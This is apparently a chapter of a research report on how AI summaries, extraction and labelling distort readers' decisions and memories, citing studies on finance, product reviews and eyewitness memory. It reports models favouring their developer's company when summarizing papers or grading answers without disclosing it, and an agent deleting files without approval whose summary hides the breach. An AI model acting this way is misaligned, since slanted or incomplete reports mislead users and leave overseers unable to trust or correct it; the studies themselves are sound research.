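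In another task, closer to summarization, the user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller job at another. The user asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user's current job was there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

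A 2001 paper on "job crafting" shows how this happened. It argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry too much about a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of responses when Anthropic made the job offer and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed, averaging 60 in the first case and 53 in the second on a scale from 0 (an argument for staying) to 100 (an argument for leaving). One summary emphasized that a team lead has more freedom to reshape the job, while another warned that reshaping has limits. Both points are reasonable, so a reader who saw only one summary would have no reason to be suspicious.

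A model summarizing a single log has far fewer options than the model that chose papers from all of the published literature, but it still has to choose which lines to mention and how to word them. The job-crafting paper shows that both choices can change when a company's name changes. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its responses when Anthropic made the offer, while the other models almost never did.

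The most direct evidence that labels can bias a model's judgement comes from a grading task. Betley and colleagues had one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write four answers to each question. In a file, they randomly attributed the answers to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, then asked coding agents to pick the best one. A fair grader would choose each label 25% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both preferred answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. They also preferred their own company's models, but less strongly. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured OpenAI's label on general questions but not on proofs. The agents' own ratings of the models' abilities didn't match these company preferences, which is evidence against the explanation that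 they chose the model they believed was better. In 500 runs per agent, neither told the user that the labels had influenced its choices.

Betley and colleagues then tried two instructions on the general questions. Telling the agent to load only the columns of the file appropriate for a fair and objective assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling it to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. The second instruction worked because an agent that never loads the labels can't be influenced by them, whereas the first left the agent to decide what fairness required.

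The same approach would be easy to try with the server log, by deleting the name of the agent's developer before anyone summarizes it. It would be harder with Rickman's care records, where gender appears throughout and the care worker sometimes needs to know it.

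## Extraction: fields, labels and quotations

Extraction is the best case for neutrality, because someone else has already decided what to look for. It is hard to see, for example, how copying a date could be slanted. But the word "extraction" covers tasks that need very different amounts of judgement.

| Task | What the model has to judge | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the date a clinical trial began | Almost nothing | Look up the date |
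| List every adverse event in the trial | What counts as an event, and whether any are left | Read the whole document |
| Label a text as for or against a policy | Where one category ends and the next begins | Have several people label it |
| Choose three representative quotations | What the source as a whole is like | Compare with the whole source, with no agreed answer |

Even the first task, extracting a field, can go wrong if the request is vague. For a clinical trial, a field called "date" could hold the date of registration, the date the first patient joined or the date the results came out. A more precise request solves this problem, but it doesn't solve the problems with the later tasks.

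### Finding every item

An adverse event is something harmful that happens to a patient during a trial. To list all of them, a model has to search the entire document and decide, for example, whether nausea and vomiting in the same patient are one event or two. Researchers score the results by precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model returned.

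Current models tend to have better precision than recall. The model that listed claims from Google's AI Overviews for checking, for example, had a precision of about 98% and a recall of about 83%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern with the cancer papers. Someone reviewing a drug's safety would probably prefer the opposite, a list with a few false alarms and nothing missing, because crossing out a wrong entry takes much less time than rereading the document for a missing one.

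### What the list of fields leaves out

Perfect precision and recall would still not make a table a fair account of its source. Suppose the company from the server log example asks for four fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task completed | Yes |
| Deadline met | Yes |
| Space freed | 210 GB |
| Invoices still missing | 0 |

Every value in this table is correct, but a reviewer who saw only the table would let the agent keep deleting files. Adding a field called "Policy broken" might not help. Each batch was within the size the policy allows without approval, so an extractor that applied the policy literally could enter "No". A field called "Manager approved the deletion" would reveal the problem, but the person who writes the list of fields would have to suspect such a problem beforehand. A field for "anything else of note" would help catch problems that person didn't anticipate, though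 it amounts to asking for a summary.

Lecture slides from the NBER, an American economics research institute, treat deciding what to measure as a separate stage from measuring it, with its own uncertainty. Accuracy figures for extraction cover only the measuring stage. They show how often the model filled in the fields correctly, and can be just as high when the fields were badly chosen.

### Labels depend on who assigns them

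Labelling is a form of extraction in which the answer need not appear in the text. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They scored the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was above 0.8 for some tasks and about 0.2 for others. These scores may overstate how well the models label texts, because the researchers removed the texts on which human annotators had disagreed.

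Different models also label the same text differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using different prompts and settings. Disagreement between the models about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variation in the labels, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 5%. The models agreed about most responses and disagreed about a small group of borderline cases, where a reliable judge would be most useful.

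In a second test, Messing had models label whether 50 texts about state institutions favoured one country over another, then compared the labels with the majority view of nine people. Between 66% and 84% of the labels agreed with the majority, depending on the model, prompt and settings. Someone who picked one combination without testing it would not know where in that range its labels fell.

Models can also err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three small open models on six tasks with Twitter posts, found that one of them, Zephyr, systematically avoided harmful labels, but that the models did not all err the same way. A study of abuse on Twitter could therefore get a higher or lower figure depending on which model labeled the posts, so labels like these fail the independence test.

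### How accurate labels produce a false finding

A model can label nearly every text correctly and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers want to compare how many complaints to two city councils allege discrimination. The true rate p is 5% in both cities. The model finds 90% of the complaints that do allege it, which is its sensitivity s. It also wrongly flags a share f of the other complaints. The rate it measures is

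measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

In the first city f is 3%, perhaps because residents there often complain about "price discrimination" by the water company. In the second city it is 1%.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 0.90 × 5% = 4.50% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.50% |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.03 × 95% = 2.85% | 0.01 × 95% = 0.95% |
| Measured rate | 7.35% | 5.45% |
| Labels that are correct | about 97% | about 99% |

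The researchers would report that discrimination complaints are about a third more common in the first city, even though there is no difference. Collecting more data would make the error more convincing, because the gap would fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance with 1,000 complaints from each city but would easily meet it with 10,000.

The example contains two distortions that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. First, both measured rates are too high because false alarms outnumber missed complaints. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* calls this directional bias and distinguishes it from random noise, which tends to weaken real patterns. Second, a false gap appears between the groups being compared because the model's error rate differs between them.

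Finance researchers face the same difficulty with company filings. LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, describes a 2026 paper by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and colleagues, *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*. They had four models summarize the annual risk disclosures and earnings calls of large American companies, and studied two kinds of error, omission and "injection". They ask whether measures taken from such summaries are new data or the product of a biased filter. If a model omitted more risks from long disclosures than from short ones, for instance, companies that disclosed a lot would look safer than they are, and researchers relating risk to share prices would get distorted results.

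### The choice of model can decide the finding

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change research results. Their 37 tasks yielded 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

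GPT-4o did best. When the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, its labels showed none 32% of the time and the opposite difference another 4%. With the two kinds of hypothesis weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion in 31% of cases. The smallest models' labels did so in about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

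Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. The share of wrong conclusions also varied greatly by task, as the ordering by judgement would suggest. For some models, it was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology or framing.

A dishonest researcher could deliberately try many combinations of model and prompt and publish only the one that gave a statistically significant result. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. The figure was still 70% when they allowed only the seven best models.

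The share of wrong conclusions depends partly on a strict definition of "wrong". A result that just reaches statistical significance with human labels and just misses it with a model's labels counts as wrong, although the two analyses nearly agree. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they remained frequent well away from it. The human labels may also contain mistakes, and the models are no longer current. More capable models would probably make fewer errors, since the larger models in the study did, but the gains had begun to shrink among the largest.

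Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, found similar instability with some newer models. They asked five OpenAI models, including two small versions of GPT-5, whether financial headlines were good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. They then estimated how a "good news" label related to the company's share price over the next ten days. Even without the most extreme 5% of estimates at each end, the coefficients ran from −1.58 to 1.19. The label was associated with a rise in share price under some combinations of model and prompt and with a fall under others.

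Researchers often don't check for this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions, but 48 of those 85 ignored validation. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reports that in eight leading journals, measurements by language models are often central to the papers that use them, while norms for checking such measurements are still emerging.

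### Correcting the estimate with a hand-checked sample

There is a remedy for false gaps like the one between the two cities. Researchers label a random sample of the texts by hand, measure how the model's errors differ between groups, and subtract that difference from the result. Ludwig and colleagues express this for linear regression, where β̂ is the estimate from the model's labels and λ̂ is the part of it that comes from the model's errors:

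corrected estimate = β̂ − λ̂

To get λ̂, the researchers subtract the human label from the model's label for each hand-checked text and run the same regression on these differences. In the example, β̂ is the gap of 1.9 percentage points. Hand-checking would show, on average, that the model overstates the rate by 2.35 points in the first city and 0.45 points in the second. The difference is also 1.9 points, so the corrected gap is zero.

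The correction is uncertain because it rests on a small sample. If the researchers had 5,000 complaints, half from each city, and checked 250 of them by hand, the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. They would need a larger sample to tell whether a gap of 1.9 points is real. Using only the 250 hand-checked complaints would give a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the model's labels are still useful, though they need correction.

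Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts about its sponsor or the chamber it came from. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right answer about 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did, for the median analysis and for one near the bottom (the 5th percentile).

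| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% |

Without the correction, GPT-5-nano did worse than the older but larger GPT-4o, but with it the choice of model made almost no difference to how often the intervals were right. The corrected result passes something like the independence test, although the labels still fail it.

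Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates were always more precise than estimates from the hand-checked bills alone. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections reduced false findings while causing researchers to miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones than if they had simply mixed human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which on average was better than any method that used the models.

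These results conflict less than they seem to. Ludwig and colleagues show with formulas that the correction improves precision only if the model's labels are accurate enough. They tested it on a single, fairly clear-cut task, whereas Baumann and colleagues included many tasks that the models did poorly. The two papers also measure success differently, one by the average size of the error and the other by whether the result reaches statistical significance. A researcher could reasonably use the correction when sorting bills by topic and rely on people alone to judge ideology.

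Comparing several models can't replace checking by hand. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *Measurement with Validation Samples* that different models often share the same biases, so their agreement proves little. Checking by hand can also mislead if researchers check only the texts that look doubtful, because that sample will misrepresent the rest unless they know how likely each text was to be chosen and adjust for it.

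The method has two limits that matter outside research. It needs human labels that people accept as correct, which may not exist for a concept like framing. It also corrects totals and comparisons without correcting any individual label. A government could use it to estimate how many asylum interviews mention torture, but it would not help an applicant whose interview the model had mislabelled. The EU recital that treats extraction as a narrow procedural task does not distinguish between estimating totals and labelling individual cases.

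### Copied sentences that mislead

Quotations can mislead, though they seem safer than labels because they keep the source's own words. A sentence's meaning often depends on the sentences around it, and copying it separates it from them. For *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), people examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying passages from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

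One article reported that an Indian army team planned to climb Mount Everest to collect rubbish, and mentioned elsewhere that more than 200 people had died trying to reach the summit. One of the systems copied parts of sentences and put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Every word was in the article, but the summary seemed to say that the climbers had died picking up litter.

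Most of the problems were milder. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word like "he" or "that" had lost what it referred to, and in 10.7% a sentence began with a word like "but" when the sentence it connected to was missing. The systems predate today's chatbots, which would probably avoid many of these errors. A further 4.9% of summaries had no such flaw but still gave a wrong impression, for example about who had won a steak-eating contest. Better grammar would not prevent these wrong impressions. The safest system copied the first three sentences of each article, presumably because they stayed in their original context.

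### Altered quotations

Today's models generate quotations word by word and can change them. In *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025), seven models wrote 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten invented interview statements, some left-wing and some right-wing, each with a speaker's name. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, depending on the model, the speaker expressed the opposite political view from their original statement. One article showed a woman called Hannah supporting left-wing policies, although her original statement was right-wing.

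These figures do not measure how often models falsify quotations in ordinary extraction. Yoo and Shin stress that the models were told to quote accurately, but the prompt also told them to act as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage". It let them rewrite statements to fit their own stance as long as they did not present the altered text as a direct quotation. These instructions conflicted, and the models often quoted inaccurately. GPT-4o judged whether each quotation's stance had been reversed. Its judgments agreed almost perfectly with those of two people, but that test covered only one model's articles on one topic.

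The result is most relevant to people who ask for quotations and an argument at the same time, as a lawyer or campaigner might. It suggests that asking for exact wording does little to ensure it when the rest of the prompt encourages a good story.

Altered quotations are among the easiest errors to catch. Ordinary software can search the source for the exact words and check that the named speaker said them. This would expose an invented quotation attributed to Hannah, whichever model wrote it.

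Searching the source for a quotation cannot establish that it is representative. If 90 of 100 residents support a new bus lane and 10 oppose it, a report that quotes one resident from each side suggests an even split, even though both quotations are genuine. Quoting only supporters would reflect the majority but omit the objection. A model could label all 100 comments and choose quotations in proportion, but errors in the labels would then affect the selection. Drawing quotations at random would make the selection independent of the model, but some would be dull or unclear, and a small sample could still miss all 10 opponents.

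## Experiments on what readers decide and remember

In the same-decision test, some readers decide from the source and others from the summary, and researchers compare their decisions. A difference doesn't prove much by itself, since people and models can also change their answer when they read the same text twice. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in their study of company filings, in which all the readers were language models.

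### How often a summary changes the decision

Lee and colleagues used the 300 management discussions and transcripts of 297 calls with investors, all from large American companies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investor. After reading a text, the model gave the probabilities of a bad, neutral or good verdict on the company's prospects. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three readings and took the most probable verdict as the decision. The decision flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary and the source lead to different decisions.

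A flip rate ignores shifts that stop short of a new decision, so they also calculated the total variation distance (TVD) between the two sets of probabilities:

TVD = ½ (|Δbad| + |Δneutral| + |Δgood|)

Here Δ is the change in a verdict's probability when the reader gets the summary instead of the source. TVD is 0 if no probability changes, and it can't exceed 1. Two invented filings show how the measures can give conflicting results.

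| Text | Bad | Neutral | Good | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filing, source | 10% | 30% | 60% | Good |
| First filing, summary | 20% | 35% | 45% | Good |
| Second filing, source | 10% | 44% | 46% | Good |
| Second filing, summary | 10% | 46% | 44% | Neutral |

The TVD is 0.15 for the first filing and 0.02 for the second, but only the second counts as a flip. Decisions as close as the second can also flip when a model is given the same text again, so the researchers measured how often that happens.

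For filings, rereading had a flip rate of 7.0% and an average TVD of 0.050, while summaries written in one pass had a flip rate of 31.5% and an average TVD of 0.153. All four summarizers in the study, not just GPT-5.4-mini, had flip rates at least twice the rereading rate, for both calls and filings. In a smaller test that allowed longer summaries, of up to 40 bullet points, the summaries still flipped many more decisions than rereading did.

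The summarizers also shifted decisions in different directions, some making a company look better than the full text did and others making it look worse. On average, two summarizers led to the same decision for only about three-quarters of the documents. An investor who read every filing through one model's summaries could therefore be consistently biased without reading any false statements, like the judge who hears only true results from a carefully designed investigation.

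### The qualifications that went missing

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts are the main news, such as a 12% rise in revenue. Context facts help a reader interpret the news, for example that most of the rise came from buying another company. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the one-pass summaries. Call transcripts lost less context because they are shorter, so more of their facts fit into the summary.

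To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added back the context facts that the summarizer had dropped, and had the investor model read them again. This restored the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For calls, adding the dropped context restored 33% of the decisions, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts.

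Any added text could change a close decision, so the comparison with other facts is needed to isolate the effect of the missing context. It suggests that the missing context itself accounts for roughly a fifth of the flipped filings. Most of the flips remained after the context was restored, so something else must also matter, perhaps the summary's wording or the order of its points. Still, dropping the qualification and keeping the result changed what a reader decided, and the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did the same with medical research.

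### Which remedies helped

Lee and colleagues tried several other ways to condense the same documents to a similar length. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped.

| Method | Filings | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary, source read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| One pass, asking for the most important facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarizing the document in separate chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Merging summaries by two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
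| Asking for caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Choosing between two models' summaries after checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Deleting the least informative words, two programs | 43.0% and 49.8% | 40.8% and 59.7% |

The programs in the last row changed the most decisions, although they only delete words and are therefore the closest to a purely mechanical procedure.

In the most successful method, two models each write a summary that keeps caveats and comparisons. Wherever the two summaries differ, an AI agent searches the source for the disputed point. It then picks the summary that overstates less and covers the source better, without editing it. In early trials, Lee and colleagues also let the agent edit the summaries, but its edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved.

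For filings, this method clearly beat the one-pass summary with both investor models. For calls, the improvement was statistically clear with only one. The method's advantage over asking for caveats and comparisons was within the margin of error, so most of the benefit seems to come from a change to the prompt. Even the best method flipped about one decision in five, around three times as many as rereading.

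A summary that changes a reader's decision can sometimes improve it. Lee and colleagues also tested their method in a commercial product that predicts share returns. Forecasts from one-pass summaries were less accurate than forecasts from the full documents, but forecasts from the checked summaries were 8.3% better than those from the full documents, measured by correlation with actual returns. In the same-decision test, the decision of someone who read the source counts as correct, but a long document can also mislead its reader.

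All these readers were models, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. A human analyst might remember that the company had bought a competitor and notice that the summary left this out, or might be tired and accept a confidently worded sentence without questioning it. The 31.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often people would change their decisions.

### Product reviews that became more positive

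One of the studies of tone, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, also tested human readers. It has been widely covered in the press, and some of its numbers are easy to misread. An early version by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, explains how they measured each effect.

GPT-4o-mini labeled the sentiment of each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. In the published version, the two labels differed in an average of 26.42% of cases. In the early version, the rate for product reviews varied widely between models. Phi-3, a small model, changed the label for 34.5% of reviews, more than twice the rate of any other model. The rates for news interviews were closer, ranging from 21.9% to 26.2% across all four models.

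Alessa and colleagues tested whether summaries gave too much weight to the start of a text. They divided each source into thirds and used software to score how similar the summary was in meaning to the first and middle thirds. They counted a summary as biased if its score for the first third was at least 0.05 higher. In the published version, 10.12% of summaries met this condition. The measure is rough, because many writers put their main point first, and a good summary should resemble the main point. The models that summarized novels for Hicke and colleagues mostly emphasized the endings, so models may not all emphasize the same part of a text.

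*How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an account by the researchers' university, UC San Diego, describes an experiment in which 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original. Reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy refer to this difference of 32 percentage points. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes the set-up somewhat differently, as a choice between two makers of the same product, and adds that participants were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a positively slanted summary.

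The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In the early version, the models turned a negative review into a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so a shopper who reads ordinary summaries might buy slightly less. The experiment is good evidence that readers follow a summary's slant, but it doesn't show that summaries usually increase sales.

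The study's hallucination rate of 60.33% comes from a separate task that involved no summaries. The researchers gave models short descriptions of news events, some of which had happened after the models' training ended, and asked whether the descriptions were true. Each true description had a false counterpart that stated the opposite. The models were given no article, so their answers could come only from training or guesswork. The figure shows how unreliable these models were about recent news. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* put the "60% hallucination rate" in its headline beside the finding about purchases, where a reader could easily mistake it for the share of summaries that contained something false.

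Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce these problems. One prompt told the model to be an unbiased summarizer. Another method had the model summarize the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, giving each about a third of the summary's length. Some methods helped particular models with particular tasks, but none helped everywhere, and some made the models less reliable in other respects. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so newer ones might respond better to the same instructions.

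### Readers who distrust the summary

*First Impressions* (2026) studied how the placement of AI summaries affects people who also see user reviews. Participants ranked the summaries below the reviews and said that they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Warnings meant to make readers more sceptical may therefore achieve little, because these readers were already sceptical and didn't notice the influence.

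Accurate summaries can also change opinions. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions about politics. Some saw a written summary, and others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made readers conform more to the majority. The written summaries made polarized discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. Even accurate percentages leave readers with different opinions than the comments alone would have.

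### Video summaries that left out the collision

Sometimes the reader of a summary has also witnessed the event. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first checked how well models summarize a video, then tested how a misleading summary affects someone who watched it.

The videos were two animated clips, each about 25 seconds long, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference was that one junction had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, with no speculation. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives a detailed account of the results.

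Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details that the researchers considered central. Every summary contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 60% of them added something that wasn't in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian stayed out of the road.

These summaries fail the fair-coverage test about as badly as possible, but perhaps for a different reason than text summaries do. A model that summarizes a log has every line in its prompt, so if the summary omits the broken rule, the model left out information it had. A model that summarizes a video first has to work out what happened from a series of images, and it may fail to detect the collision. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes models that mistook real collisions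 for near misses because they failed to locate the moment of impact, possibly because there were so many frames. The summary that described the pedestrian as staying out of the road looks like a mistake of this kind.

Someone who has only the summary can't tell the two failures apart, but asking the model directly whether the car hit anyone would help. If the answer was correct, a better prompt might fix the summary, but if it wasn't, no instruction about what to include would fix it.

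The 95% figure comes from two very similar clips, two models and one prompt, so it isn't a general error rate. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), evaluators judged summaries of 120 clips for legal use and found that 64.2% covered every legally relevant event and 55% contained only accurate facts. That is much better than 1 in 20, but more than a third of the summaries still missed at least one legally relevant event.

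### What viewers remembered afterwards

In the second part of the study, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-option questions. Some read a summary that named the right sign, while others read one that named the wrong sign, such as a yield sign instead of a stop sign. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. SmarterArticles reports that the analysis covered 328 of the participants, and that 96.6% correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video.

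The effect was the same whether Sim and colleagues told participants that an AI or a human had written the summary, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). People who trusted AI less or knew it better were no less affected.

In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues ran similar experiments with slides of a car accident and the same two signs, and found that misleading text made people less accurate. The effect was larger when people read the text just before the test than when they read it just after seeing the slides. Sim and colleagues gave the summary and the test in one session, so they may have measured the effect near its strongest. A witness who reads a summary while preparing a statement also reads it shortly before having to recall the event.

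The gap of 39 percentage points may overstate the share of memories that the misleading summary overwrote. The accurate summary named the correct sign, which probably reminded some people who had forgotten it and so widened the gap. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza also argued in 1985 that, in experiments of this type, a person who never noticed the sign has no memory to lose and may simply choose the one in the text. This distinction matters for a theory of memory, but an investigator who relies on the witness gets the wrong answer whether the text replaced a memory or filled a gap.

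The misleading summaries also came from deliberate edits rather than ordinary model errors. The researchers inserted the wrong sign into AI-written summaries so that they could control exactly what each person read. Wrong details of some kind are common, since 65% of the unedited summaries contained at least one critical inaccuracy. But the most striking error in the first part of the study was an omission, while the second part tested a substitution. A summary that left out the collision probably would not make people forget that they had watched a car hit a pedestrian.

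An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than others, and the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that introduced the false details during a conversation had a larger effect. Sim and colleagues asked directly about a single detail, which probably makes an effect easier to detect. One misleading sentence may distort memory less reliably in a longer text that covers many events.

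### Whether a human reader would catch the error

None of these studies directly measured how often an ordinary summary changes a person's decision. Lee and colleagues tested ordinary summaries on models, while the purchase and memory experiments tested people on summaries that researchers had selected or edited. Together, the studies make it likely that ordinary summaries change some human decisions.

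The experiments are more informative about whether human reviewers will correct a model's mistakes. Participants in the memory experiment had seen the event themselves, but many still gave the answer from the summary, even when they knew that an AI had written it. Most reviewers have not seen the event that a summary describes, so they have even less to compare it with.

The experiment tested memory, though, and a reviewer who has the recording can check that instead. Some errors are also too obvious to mislead a witness, and an officer who saw a collision would surely question a report that didn't mention it. The errors most likely to get through are plausible details that the witness paid little attention to, such as which sign stood at the junction or who spoke first. The order of the steps probably matters too, because a witness who reads the summary before writing down what happened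 has no independent account to compare it with and may absorb its mistakes.

Police forces are adopting such tools before these questions are settled. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a system that two American police departments used routinely to analyse audio from body cameras, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. The paper recommends treating automated analysis of the footage as an input to human review, and evaluating it under the conditions in which the police use it. If the reviewer is the officer who wore the camera, the evaluation would also have to measure how much the officer's memory changes after reading the output.

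## What happens when summaries are summarized again

In the experiments on readers, each summary was made directly from its source. In practice, a text may pass through a model several times before anyone reads it. A news site condenses a press release, a browser condenses the news story, and a chatbot condenses what the browser displays. An AI agent on a long task rewrites its own notes whenever it runs out of space. At each step the previous output becomes the source, so a checker who compares the final text only with the version just before it may find nothing wrong.

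### Retelling as a research method

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this process in people. In experiments published in 1932, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. Researchers call this a transmission chain, and the children's game of telephone works the same way.

Passing material along a chain of people makes small preferences visible because each person adds to the changes made by the one before. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains of adults who each learned a miniature language from the previous person's output. Each learner had only a weak preference for regular patterns, but the irregular variation gradually disappeared from the language.

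Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT in place of the human participants in five earlier experiments. They asked the model to shorten each story from those experiments, then to shorten its own summary, until it had produced three successive summaries. They ran five such chains per experiment and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

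| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 points |
| Threats | Other product information | 52 points |

In one story, a wife cooks for a dinner party, which fits the stereotype, and goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which doesn't. The model also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. A man who takes an old woman's bag could be helping or robbing her, and the summaries mostly made such people look worse.

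People had shown the same preferences with these stories, though not always in the same way. Early in the human chains, details that contradicted the stereotype survived better, whereas ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from its first summary. In every experiment, most of the change happened in the first summary and later ones mostly repeated it, so a single summary would have revealed these preferences.

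### Drift towards a stable end point

Longer chains can show where a text ends up. For *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues gave six models 20 texts and one of three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and programs scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

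final value = I + s · initial value

A line with slope s and intercept I relates a text's starting score to its final score. Texts keep most of their original character when s is near 1, and end up with almost the same score wherever they began when s is near 0. Perez and colleagues call that shared score an attractor, with position I/(1 − s) and strength 1 − |s|. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5. A text that starts at 0.9 then ends at 0.58, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.42, so both move most of the way to the attractor.

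Texts drifted most strongly toward attractors when models continued them and least when models rephrased them. This is mildly reassuring, because summarizing is closer to rephrasing than to continuing a text. The attractors also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. A model's first output did not reliably predict its later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but more toxic by the ninth.

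Meaning can drift even in translation, where nothing is supposed to be left out. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000 in the text. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

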